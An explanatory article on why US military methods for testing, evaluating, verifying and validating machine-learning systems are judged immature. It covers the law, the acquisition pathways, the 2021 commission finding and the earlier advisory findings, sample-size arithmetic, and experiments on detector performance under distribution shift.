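# US Defense Findings That Methods for Testing Military AI Are Immature

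## How the US military tests what it buys, and what a learned system is

The United States Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, tests weapons and software before putting them into wide use. It developed its methods for aircraft, missiles, vehicles and conventional computer programs. Since about 2010, defense advisers, a congressional commission and the Pentagon's own testers have judged those methods immature for machine learning, meaning software that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The military can run trials of such software, but it is unclear how much a commander who has to rely on it somewhere else can conclude from a good result.

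### The four parts of TEVV

Defense writers abbreviate test, evaluation, verification and validation as TEVV. An imaginary purchase shows how the four differ. The Army wants software that processes drone video and draws a box around every vehicle, so that an analyst doesn't have to watch hours of empty road. The contract requires the software to find at least 90 per cent of vehicles in daylight.

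Testing means running the software and recording what happens. For example, a crew might fly a drone over a range with 200 trucks and record that its detection software draws boxes around 184 of them.

Evaluation means judging what that record is worth. The detector found 92 per cent of the trucks, but with a sample of 200 the true rate could plausibly be between about 87 and 95 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Even that range assumes that each truck was an independent draw from the conditions the Army cares about. An evaluator would also look at what the sixteen missed trucks had in common. If all sixteen were under camouflage netting, that would be the most important result of the day, and the average would not show it.

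Verification compares the system with its written specification, while validation compares it with the need that led the Army to buy it. The detector here probably meets its specified 90 per cent, though the evidence is rather thin. If the analysts mostly have to find vehicles under trees at dusk, and the contract doesn't mention this, the detector can pass verification and still fail validation. More testing against the contract won't reveal the problem.

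The official definitions are narrower. The instruction that governs operational testing across the Department of Defense, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines verification and validation in its glossary only for models and simulations. In the drone example, validation in that sense would mean checking whether a simulator's artificial drone footage resembles the real world closely enough for its intended use. The instruction also mentions verification and validation of "AI capabilities" but doesn't define the words for that purpose. A reader who sees "validated" in a test document therefore has to check what the testers validated.

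### Developmental and operational testing

The department divides testing by purpose and by who is in charge. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes developmental testing as work by contractors and the government that gives feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. The drone detector's engineers would run it on stored footage, learn that it makes errors in low sun, change something and run it again. They would expect such failures at this stage, when failures cost little.

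Operational testing comes later, and the government conducts it. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. In such a test, ordinary soldiers would use the detector during an exercise, in bad weather, while an opposing force hides its trucks. The Department of Defense measures effectiveness by whether a unit with the equipment can carry out its mission. Suitability covers whether the unit can keep the equipment working in the field, including its reliability, maintenance, training and safety. A highly accurate detector could still fail on either count if its false alarms led analysts to ignore it.

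Each military department has its own operational test agency, which reports directly to the head of the service rather than through the programme manager whose product it tests. Developmental testing is more closely tied to the programme. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees it for the whole department and also sets policy on technology development and prototyping. The under secretary approves the developmental test strategy for some of the largest programmes and advises on the others. The department encourages the two kinds of testing to share events and data, because a flaw costs less to fix when operational testers see it early.

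The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the Defense Department's operational testing. Congress created the post in 1983. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and the office is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The Director may give opinions directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, send observers to any operational test, and see any department records the work requires. Operational testing of a major programme may not begin until the Director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many copies of a major new system the department must buy for the tests.

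But the Director's authority is limited. Section 139 allows the Director only to advise on developmental testing, so the office does not oversee the stage at which a contractor picks training data or settles on a model. After operational testing, the Director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the items are "effective and suitable for combat". The Director cannot stop a weapon, because someone else makes the production decision, and the legal condition for production is met whether the report is damning or favourable. The report has force because the defense committees of Congress receive exactly the same version as the Secretary.

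Congress amended section 139 in December 2025. It told the Director to ensure that operational testing supports the acquisition system's objectives, and told the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

### What the law requires before full-rate production

Factories usually begin with a small batch, called low-rate initial production, which supplies the articles for testing. The strongest legal requirement applies before production can go further. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond that batch until its initial operational testing is complete and the congressional committees have received the Director's report.

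Congress added conditions to stop a programme from meeting this requirement in name only. An assessment based entirely on computer modelling, simulation or a review of design documents does not count. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test unless the Secretary plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. A contractor that helped develop the system may not set the criteria for judging it.

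Section 4171 controls production in quantity, not first use. If the department decides to deploy a major system before the full-rate decision, the Director has to report "as soon as practicable" afterwards, but deployment can proceed before the report. The arrangement also presupposes manufacturing. Software has no obvious counterpart to the step from a small batch to a large one, because the ten-thousandth copy of a vehicle detector costs almost nothing and can be released the same afternoon as the first.

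Whether a programme is covered depends mostly on its expected cost. *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, section 4201 of the U.S. Code, sets the threshold at more than $1 billion of expected spending on research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. Until December 2025 the figures were $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars, so part of the increase is inflation. The Secretary can designate other programmes as major. The definition excludes three groups regardless of cost: rapid prototyping and rapid fielding programmes, business systems bought under separate guidance, and, since December 2025, programmes for software and certain associated hardware.

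The Director can bring a programme back under scrutiny by designating it as major for the purposes of the office under section 139, which sets no minimum cost. Section 4171 uses this broader definition of a major programme for its rules on test plans and reports, but it uses the ordinary definition for its rule that initial operational testing be complete before full-rate production.

### The acquisition pathways

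Those exemptions follow from the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, which the department adopted in January 2020 to speed up its purchasing. Programme managers choose among its six pathways based on what they are buying, and may combine them. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years for a similar group in 2019.

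Two of the pathways cover business systems and services. The other four matter for weapons:

| Pathway | Purpose and pace | Operational testing under the 2024 instruction | Major programme in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Large weapons, through a series of milestone decisions | Test master plan, then a full operational test before full-rate production | Yes, above the cost line |
| Middle tier | Rapid prototyping and rapid fielding | Test strategy needed to enter; the Director approves it for systems under the office's oversight | No |
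| Urgent capability | Urgent needs, with fielding in under two years | Enough testing to inform fielding, then an assessment after deployment | No exemption by name |
| Software | First release within a year of committing funds, then at least yearly | Testers follow the developer's own tests; a full test or a lighter assessment, depending on how critical the release is | No, since December 2025 |

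Programmes that fall outside section 4171 are still subject to testing rules. The Department of Defense applies its 2024 instruction to every pathway, and a companion manual of the same date covers AI. But the department can change or relax these rules itself, whereas changing section 4171 takes an act of Congress. The defense law of December 2025 loosened testing requirements further by creating an alternative test pathway. According to War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, certain software programmes and fast-moving capabilities are eligible for this pathway but not guaranteed its use.

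Military AI has mostly been developed outside the rules for major programmes. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee of outside experts reported to the Air Force that it had not yet acquired any modern AI through the standard process for a major programme. The Air Force's AI work was research projects, demonstrations, prototypes and upgrades to existing systems, and each project improvised its own testing. The committee thought most of the projects had followed sound commercial practice, but it saw no way for improvised methods to scale. It is an open question whether the software pathway is the right place for such systems. Lugo and Davis take up this question in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) because these systems depend on changing data and evolving models.

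### Written rules and learned behaviour

A programmer could write the drone detector by hand. The program might compare each video frame with the one before it to find what moved, keep any moving patch between 3 and 12 metres long, discard patches off the road, and draw boxes around the rest. A tester can read each step in the code, ask which requirement it serves, and design a trial around it, such as one with an object slightly shorter than 3 metres and another slightly longer. If the detector misses a parked truck, the programmer can tell that it did so because the truck was not moving, and knows which line to change.

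Rules like these break down quickly on real footage, which is why developers turned to machine learning. They collect many thousands of frames in which people have already drawn boxes around the vehicles. They choose a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers in it, and a training procedure tunes the numbers. Write x for a frame, y for the boxes people drew on it, and f(x; θ) for the boxes the network draws when its adjustable numbers have the values θ. Training searches for values of θ that make the average error over n frames small:

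(1/n) × Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here L is a penalty that grows as the network's boxes differ more from the human ones. Nobody specifies what a vehicle is. Any rule the network follows is spread across the millions of values in θ, and a tester will not find a single value that means "longer than 3 metres". If most of the training frames show trucks on desert roads, the network may have learned to respond to dust plumes or hard shadows instead of the trucks. It would still score well on similar frames, and reading the code would not reveal the mistake.

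The National Academies committee held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to aircraft, but it listed differences that call for new approaches to testing. Data become central, and they may be skewed, corrupted or incomplete. The system's behaviour can be predicted only statistically. Adversaries can attack the model itself, and its decisions are hard to explain or audit. Fielded systems also keep changing as they take in new data, so testing has to continue after deployment.

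A trained network does not have to keep learning in the field. Developers commonly freeze it, and a frozen detector given the same frame twice will ordinarily draw the same boxes. How often it will be right about new frames is a statistical question. A frozen network changes in steps, when developers retrain it and issue a new version. This happens often enough to matter. The committee's main case study was Project Maven, the department's early effort to find objects in drone footage with machine learning, and one of its lessons was that models need retraining as operating conditions shift.

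An AI-enabled system is a military system in which at least one component learned its behaviour from data. The other components are usually engineered in the ordinary way. In the drone example, programmers wrote the code that steers the camera, transmits the video and sets the confidence score a detection needs before a box appears on the analyst's screen. Established test methods still work on all of that code.

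The department gets guidance on testing the learned component from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI office), which succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. The office also recommends methods for testing AI and helps develop common test tools, but the officials who already approved test plans still do so. Outside the department, the most prominent critic of existing practice was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018. In its final report of March 2021, the commission concluded that AI would need "an entirely new type" of test and evaluation.

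## The 2021 commission finding and the ones before it

The commission (NSCAI) gave its verdict on testing in a chapter about confidence in AI. The chapter's published summary, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, begins by warning that AI systems that routinely fail to work as designed would lose the support of leaders, operators, Congress and the public. The commissioners wanted people to have good reasons for relying on AI, and they looked to testing to provide them.

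### Justified confidence, trust and assurance

The commission took the term "justified confidence" from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard on systems and software assurance, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". The more people intend to depend on a system, the stronger those grounds must be, so no fixed amount of evidence is enough for every use. Consider a detector that finds trucks in drone footage. A trial with 200 trucks might be enough if the Army used the detector only to help analysts choose where to look first, but would be far too small if the Army used it to filter out footage before analysts saw it.

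Justified confidence is easy to confuse with trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on a system. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance in the conditions where people will use it. Assurance consists of evidence and an argument connecting that evidence to a claim about how the system will behave, both of which an outsider can inspect. Confidence is justified when it doesn't exceed what the assurance supports.

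D.M. Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the department, said that TEVV "produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments", a line that the National Academies committee quoted in 2023. On that description, the argument comes before the trials. Someone writes down why the detector should work at dusk, notices which step has no evidence to support it, and designs a test for that step.

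Suppose a contractor shows the drone detector to a brigade's staff on a clear morning, and it finds every truck. Within a month, the analysts have stopped watching any footage it leaves unmarked, though nobody has tested it at dusk or over woodland. They have almost no assurance, so their confidence in the detector is unjustified. That would be true even if it turned out to be excellent, because they would have been right only by luck.

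Suppose testers spend a year trying the same detector at dusk, over woodland and against camouflage netting, with good results throughout. They write an argument that ties each trial to a condition the brigade expects to meet. In its first week with the unit, the detector marks a row of hay bales as vehicles, and the analysts switch the boxes off. The detector is now useless to them despite the strong assurance, and another year of accuracy trials would change little. The analysts probably need to see the evidence, train with the detector and learn which mistakes it tends to make.

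The commissioners noted that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, and they wanted better ways to measure how a human and a machine perform together. The National Academies committee later listed user trust and justified confidence as separate things for testers to assess. The term "justified confidence" had become common by then. In September 2022 the academies held a three-day workshop for their Board on Army Research and Development, and published the proceedings as *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023).

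The commission used the idea more loosely than the standard does. It began with a concern about what will make people willing to adopt AI, which is a matter of trust, and a well-staged demonstration can win adoption for a while without any assurance. The commission also said that those who use AI must decide how much confidence is enough in each circumstance, but it offered no threshold and no procedure for setting one.

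### The argument behind the finding

The reasoning that leads to the commission's verdict on testing has four steps:

1. Learned systems are often brittle at the edges of their competence, and it is hard to anticipate where those edges lie.
2. Users need assurance that the systems will perform as intended, including when they interact with people and with other systems, and the testing of legacy systems does not provide enough of it.
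3. As a result, agencies lack common metrics for judging whether a system will perform as intended.
4. The government therefore needs "an entirely new type of TEVV", and has to fund the research to create it.

The claim about brittleness has the best support. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), a long memo of interim proposals, set out the detail eight months before the commission's final report. It described systems that perform poorly when conditions differ from those of the test, attackers who contaminate training data, and failures that appear only when developers join several systems together, even though no single component has an error. The memo's notes cite research and industry experience for much of this. The commission also qualified the claim, conceding in a footnote to the chapter summary that ordinary software and human beings have limits to their competence too.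 According to the commission, AI differs because there is less science to explain why, when and how it fails. That judgment reflects the knowledge available in 2021, and research could overturn it.

The commission's finding depends mostly on its claim about legacy testing, which is the claim it supported least. In the chapter summary, the commissioners cited no source for it and described no system that passed the established tests and then failed in use. They gave their reasons in the 2020 memo. The department traditionally tested systems when they were nearly ready, whereas AI developers test and revise continuously. Testers cannot easily be sure how an AI system will behave in an unfamiliar environment, so they have to validate it for each use and recertify it regularly. AI applications also vary so much that they need a variety of test methods, many of which still require research.

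These reasons are plausible, but most of them concern when and how often testers work. They support testing earlier, more often and separately for each use about as well as they support a new kind of testing. The commission also wrote in the memo that existing methods, such as detailed records of a system's performance and techniques for detecting a change in conditions, already let operators monitor AI continuously. The commission's evidence suggests that the department's customary practice is inadequate, but the commission asserted, without really showing, that the methods themselves had to be new from the ground up.

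Another difficulty with the claim is that testing alone was never enough for the most demanding legacy systems either. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the principle that testing alone cannot provide assurance where people need very high levels of confidence. Engineers make up the difference by thoroughly understanding the system. For a conventional flight-control computer, they can study the design and reason about situations that no trial covered. They have much less of that understanding when a component is learned. If that is right, tests are no worse than they were before machine learning, but they now have to support conclusions that they never supported alone.

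The commission's argument is weakest on metrics. It presented the lack of common metrics as a result of the shortcomings of legacy testing, but agencies could lack them simply because nobody has made the agencies agree. Some measures are easy to count, such as the share of trucks a detector finds and its false alarms per hour. It is much harder to judge from those counts how the detector will perform in woodland at dusk, and two agencies could adopt identical metrics without getting any closer to that judgement. The missing metrics look like a separate problem, and probably an easier one to fix.

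If the testing used for legacy systems does not provide enough assurance for AI, and the military intends to use AI anyway, then it needs something more, but not necessarily something "entirely new." The National Academies committee, which largely agreed with the commission, still held that the basic principles of systems engineering carry over.

Defense One (2021), a news outlet that covers the military, reported that the commission's 15 members included representatives of Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. Companies that sell AI gain when the government buys more of it, so these members had a conflict of interest. Asked about bias, the commissioner Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups. Horvitz had also abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the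 private sector. According to the NSCAI's account of its own process, it held five public plenary sessions, lasting about 15 hours in all, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The conflict of interest seems a bigger problem for the recommendations, which include government test beds for commercial AI products, than for the finding, because saying that nobody can yet test AI properly is unlikely to help sell it.

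### "Not sufficient" or "inefficient"

The National Academies committee quoted the commission's finding in an altered form on the first page of its 2023 summary. The committee cited page 137 of the commission's final report, but its wording for the testing of legacy systems is "inefficient at providing these assurances". The commission's own summary of the chapter uses "not sufficient", as does NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which the commission circulated that January, two months before the final version.

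The committee's quotation also replaces TEVV with T&E and leaves out the sentence about common metrics without marking the gap. "Inefficient" is almost certainly another copying error, since the committee described current Air Force practices elsewhere in the same summary as "insufficient" for AI.

"Inefficient" and "not sufficient" call for different remedies. If legacy testing were merely inefficient, the Air Force could buy more flight hours, hide more trucks and eventually have its assurance. If legacy testing is not sufficient, more trials of the same kind will still leave a gap, and someone has to work out what would fill it. This is why the commission asked for research as well as for ranges and tools. Its wording also gives officials no support for dropping field trials, as "inefficient" might have, because a test can be necessary without being sufficient.

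### What the commission recommended

In the final version of the chapter, the commission told the department to "tailor and develop" its policies and capabilities for TEVV. It named four pieces of work:

- build a framework and a culture in which testing is continuous;
- make test tools easier to get across the department;
- update or create test ranges for AI, including virtual ones;
- restructure the processes behind the requirements for design, development and testing.

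The January draft had called for "a sweeping package" of processes, methods and resources but had no item on requirements. The addition of one matters because better test ranges cannot make up for a missing requirement, such as operation at dusk in the drone contract.

The final report also has Blueprints for Action, which give more detailed steps for each chapter. According to the National Academies committee, which endorsed this recommendation, the commission wanted testing to be part of setting requirements, development, deployment, training and maintenance. It also wanted "runtime monitoring of operational behavior", in which software or people watch how a system behaves while the military is using it. This would make testing closer to a permanent activity than it is under the department's arrangements for aircraft and missiles, where an operational test has an end date.

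The commission wanted the military to test its own AI systems. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency responsible for measurement standards, to provide standards, performance metrics and tools for "qualified confidence" in AI models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes. NIST was to update these regularly with help from industry and universities.

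The 2020 memo gives more detail on what the department's framework should contain. The commission wanted a process for writing requirements that testers can check and that describe realistic operational performance. It also wanted test methods and metrics that cover resistance to attack, standards for the quality of training and test data, and rules on when a new use or environment calls for another evaluation. Testing would begin with the learned component and work outwards. Testers would first run the drone detector on stored footage, then inside the whole video system, then with an analyst at the screen, and finally with the unit using it in an exercise.

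Common testing practices for similar systems, such as those that detect objects in overhead imagery, would also let the department compare rival products and quickly find a substitute when an enemy compromised one. The commission also wanted shared tools for building test beds that mix live and simulated conditions. Research centres without a profit motive would use separate test beds to evaluate commercial AI for military tasks.

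The commission expected the department to start with AI for narrow, defined uses, and probably not to let systems learn on their own in the field where safety was at stake. It offered the carmaker Tesla as an example to follow. Tesla collects data from its customers' cars, uses it to update its models in a controlled environment, and tests the changes before sending an update to the fleet. This gives testers a fixed version to evaluate, but every update needs a new evaluation.

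The memo also introduced the Key Considerations, a set of recommended practices for all national security agencies. The contents list in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* shows that the commission included an abridged version in the final report. The practices relevant to testing include looking for blind spots, checking whether the data represent the setting where people will use the system, and comparing its performance with the best current alternative, which may be a human. Agencies should evaluate a human-machine team as a whole. They should also have groups attack the system to find its weaknesses, monitor it after deployment, and retest it when it moves to a new class of task. Systems an agency buys should meet the same standards as those it builds.

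Much of the "entirely new type" of testing consists of practices that testers of conventional weapons already know, applied earlier, for longer and separately for each use. But the commission also identified real gaps in knowledge. It wrote that "significant work" remained before anyone could say what the right metrics were, and that researchers needed better ways to predict how separately built AI systems will behave once they are connected. The memo gave a lead organisation six months to write the common framework, which is enough time to collect existing methods and get the services to agree on them, but hardly enough to invent the missing ones. The department adopted several of the recommendations between 2021 and 2024.

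### Earlier findings, from 2010 to 2019

The Air Force's chief scientist had reached most of the same conclusion about eleven years earlier. In May 2010 Werner Dahm, who then held that post, published *Technology Horizons*, a plan for two decades of Air Force research. Its main theme was that the Air Force should use autonomous systems far more, largely to save manpower. Dahm wrote that this would depend on "entirely new methods" of verification and validation, which is nearly the same wording as the commission's "entirely new type of TEVV."

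Dahm argued that highly adaptable systems are "inherently unverifiable by today's methods" because they have so many possible inputs that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of them. As a result, he argued, nobody could certify such systems for anything beyond comparatively trivial uses. The number of possible inputs grows very fast with their size. A black-and-white image only ten pixels wide and ten high can take 2¹⁰⁰ different forms, which is more than 10³⁰.

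But ordinary software can also have too many possible inputs to test. A routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, and nobody tries them all. Engineers accept the routine because they can read the code and reason about every input at once. Dahm's conclusion also depends on the premise that no such reasoning is available for a highly adaptable system, and Dahm stressed this lack of suitable methods in the covering letter to the Air Force's leaders. Dahm went further in a talk, saying that people lacked even a broad understanding of how to go about the task, according to the Edwards Air Force Base newspaper's report, *Chief scientist describes future technology*.

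In the letter, Dahm also guessed that the problem might take a decade or more to solve. He warned that an adversary that did not require certification could field such systems first, because they are relatively easy to build but not to certify. The report gives the chief scientist's own views, and a notice at the front states that they are not the official position of the Air Force or the department.

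A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, finished gathering information in October 2011 and published its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), in July 2012. In a summary for industry, the Autonomy COI (2015), a group that coordinated the Defense Department's research on autonomy, said the task force had advised the department to create techniques for both developmental and operational testing that focus on the "unique challenges of autonomy". By 2015, test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) was one of the four areas in the group's research portfolio.

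The task force's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), wrote in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* that their instructions included looking for missed opportunities and for "more aggressive application of autonomy". The board concluded that the department was underusing the technology, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. Better testing was one of the things that would let the department use more of it.

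In a June 2016 study, its second on autonomy, the Defense Science Board distinguished building operators' trust in autonomous systems from making the systems more trustworthy. The board considered department-wide reforms of this sort far more important, and more urgent, than any single programme. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, the board also asked for new frameworks for testing, modelling and simulation. The commission later raised similar concerns about people trusting systems too much or too little.

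JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government, examined deep learning in a January 2017 report on AI research for the Defense Department. The group doubted that software engineers' methods of verification and validation would work on deep learning networks, and thought this might rule out some military uses. In 2019, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, assessed the department's readiness for AI. They judged that existing test methods came nowhere near ensuring that AI would perform well and safely, especially where lives depend on it, and added that the problem was not unique to the military.

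The agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it may appear. They were separate groups with separate instructions, but their studies were advisory and relied on briefings, interviews and published papers. Dahm drew on working groups, site visits and several hundred documents. None of the groups set out to measure the problem by putting AI systems through the established tests and then tracking how they performed in use. Their findings are the considered opinions of experts, some of whom probably read one another's work.

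Defense Innovation Marketplace, the department's website for companies that do defence research, repeated Dahm's sentence on the lack of suitable methods almost word for word on its page *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*. *Trust and Certification of Autonomous Systems*, a later research abstract, quoted a version of the sentence and called the point "well established", but the only support it gave in that passage was Dahm's report. The three documents should therefore be counted as one opinion rather than as separate findings.

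The advisers also did not all mean the same technology. Dahm wrote about adaptable autonomous systems in general. In the 2012 study, autonomy meant automating a particular function within programmed limits, which describes software that a programmer could have written by hand. According to the National Academies committee, deep learning returned to prominence only in 2012. The early findings therefore can't confirm what the commission said about learned systems being brittle, but they suggest that part of the difficulty of testing is older than machine learning and comes from giving any machine a wide range of situations to handle without supervision.

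Similar remedies also recur. The department's page for companies describes a monitor that checks an autonomous system while it runs. If the system strays outside acceptable limits, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified by conventional means. In 2021 the commission recommended architectures that monitor each component's performance and handle errors when something appears abnormal. Such designs limit how much depends on the complex part, so weaker grounds for confidence in it can be enough under the commission's own standard, although the part is no easier to test.

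Each of these bodies wanted the military to use more autonomy or AI, so their verdict on testing is more credible in one respect, because it weakened their own case. But Dahm was writing a plan for research spending, and a problem that might take a decade to solve is a good reason to fund research.

In 2023, the National Academies committee echoed the commission's recommendation on continuous testing and added its own evidence from the Air Force. After interviewing the service's test leaders and reviewing what it had in place, the committee found no service-wide policies or infrastructure for testing autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and no service-wide group of AI experts. These findings are direct evidence about one service's preparations, but they don't show whether a well-staffed, well-equipped test force could have got the assurance it needed from the methods it already had.

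## Why ordinary test evidence does not carry over to learned systems

A good test result predicts later performance only if several assumptions hold. There must be enough trials, and they must resemble use in the field and cover the combinations of conditions that matter. The system must not change after testing, its parts must work together as they did when tested separately, and no enemy can be searching for cases the testers missed. Machine learning weakens all these assumptions, although most of the problems predate it and some have partial remedies.

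In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices and drew up a similar list for AI agents. These are systems that choose their own steps and use other software as tools. They found that the weak point is the inference from test results to claims about the fielded system. A tester can run every trial properly and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. But they ran no experiments, and inferred most of the problems from how agents work. Experiments on simpler systems, such as image detectors, give firmer evidence about several of the assumptions.

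### How many trials a failure rate takes

Suppose the Army wants the drone detector to discard empty footage before an analyst sees it, and will accept at most one missed vehicle in 100. Testers show the detector n vehicles and it finds every one. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want n large enough that a detector with a miss rate of p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

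(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100, testers need 299 trials without a miss. They need 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate, so showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

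These numbers are minimums. A test that permits one miss needs 473 trials to support the 1 in 100 claim. Good systems also often fail tests that allow no misses. A detector that misses 1 vehicle in 200, half the rate the Army allows, would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. Engineers sometimes accept much smaller tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites a claim that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The formula gives 22, so the smaller number must depend on some further assumption about the system.

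*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives an aviation example in which a detector may have at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of missing a certain airport sign during a taxi operation. By the formula, showing this directly would take 14,978 taxi operations without a miss.

A computer can run a detector on 30,000 stored images in an afternoon. But neighbouring frames look almost alike, so 30,000 frames from ten flights do not count as 30,000 independent trials. In the aviation example, the requirement for single images is calculated as if they were independent. On that assumption, a detector that misses a vehicle in 10 per cent of frames would miss it in four consecutive frames only once in 10,000. But if dirt on the lens causes the misses, the detector will miss the vehicle in all four frames.

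The same arithmetic applies to systems that don't use machine learning. The sample-size problem is old, but it is worse for learned systems because understanding their design provides less support for the claim being tested.

Bayesian methods can help because they let testers combine new results with prior knowledge. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common approach that starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that starting point, 298 clean trials support the 1 in 100 claim, which saves one trial. Larger savings require real prior information, such as results from developmental testing. A cautious assessor may need more trials than the simple formula gives. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives an example in which one of the bounds on the failure rate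 is 1 in 10,000 and the totals range from 46,861 to 51,882 failure-free demands.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has sponsored research on how to learn more from fewer trials. Virginia Tech led the work, which involved seven research organisations, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center published the results in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). The researchers used the Army's Stryker vehicles to compare Bayesian methods for pooling developmental and operational test results. Pooling helped, but the answers depended on the assumptions used, so testers have to be able to defend them.

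The same researchers tried choosing tests in sequence, using simulations of a self-driving car's vision system at several levels of realism. After each test, their method picked the next one by weighing the computing it required against the uncertainty it would remove. The method reached the target with 17 tests, mostly in crude simulations, and used 1.61 units of computing. Using only the most realistic simulation took 10 tests and 4.34 units. Even the most realistic tests were still simulations, and the method needs an estimate of how likely each kind of test is to reflect real performance, which is often unknown for a new learned system.

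Tests that are easy to repeat matter because some military trials allow only a limited number of runs. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center reported that electronic warfare test facilities typically allow a couple of thousand runs over a few weeks. Two thousand runs without a failure would support a claim that the system fails at most about once in 670 runs.

### Whether the test cases resemble the field

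Suppose the detector misses 1 per cent of vehicles in scenes like its training footage and 30 per cent in unfamiliar scenes. If 1 per cent of the scenes in the test set are unfamiliar, the testers will see a miss rate of about 1.3 per cent:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0129

If 10 per cent of the scenes in the field are unfamiliar, the miss rate there will be 3.9 per cent:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.039

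The detector is three times worse in the field, although it has not changed. A larger test set drawn in the same way would only measure the 1.3 per cent more precisely.

Testers can reduce the problem by reporting the two kinds of scene separately and weighting them to match the field. But a test set of 1,000 scenes would contain only ten unfamiliar ones. If the detector failed on three of the ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate in unfamiliar scenes would run from about 7 to 65 per cent, and its estimated miss rate in the field would run from about 1.6 to 7.4 per cent. The testers also need to know the mix of scenes in the field, which depends on where the next war is fought. The National Academies committee said that fielded models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data.

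Recent experiments suggest that the drop can be much larger than in this example. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors of different designs that find people in drone images for search and rescue, all trained on images taken in clear daylight. They altered the test images to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, rain and low light, at three strengths each. With two sets of images, and the unaltered versions for comparison, they obtained 168 results. They set each detector's confidence threshold once, on clear images, and kept it fixed, as a rescue team would have to.

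In one of the two image sets, rain reduced the number of people the detectors found by at most 11 per cent. When the experimenters cut the light to 4.5 per cent of its original level, which they compare to a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either set. A check on 300 real night images gave almost the same result, with 2 of 759 people found. Further training on milder low light raised the share of people found at the darkest level to between 6 and 19 per cent, but didn't help with the real night images.

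This shows that a good score in daylight does not indicate how well a detector will work at dusk. It doesn't show that detectors can't work at night, since these were trained on daylight images. The failures were also hard to notice, because a detector's output is the same whether it misses everyone in a frame or the frame is empty. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who are at a high school, have published their code and the result for every condition, so others can check the work.

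Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, compared 35 versions of object detectors on images of two kinds of landmine. They trained the detectors on scenes in Italy, then tested them on other images from Italy and on images from the United States. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the boxes a detector draws overlap more closely with the true ones. The best score on the Italian scenes was 0.908, from YOLOv12-Small. The best on the American scenes was 0.799, from RF-DETR-Large. A buyer who looked only at the Italian results would not have chosen the best detector for the American scenes.

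Lekhak and colleagues also found that the original labels for the American images swapped the two mine types. Correcting the labels raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points. A tester using the original labels could easily have blamed the detectors for the labeling error.

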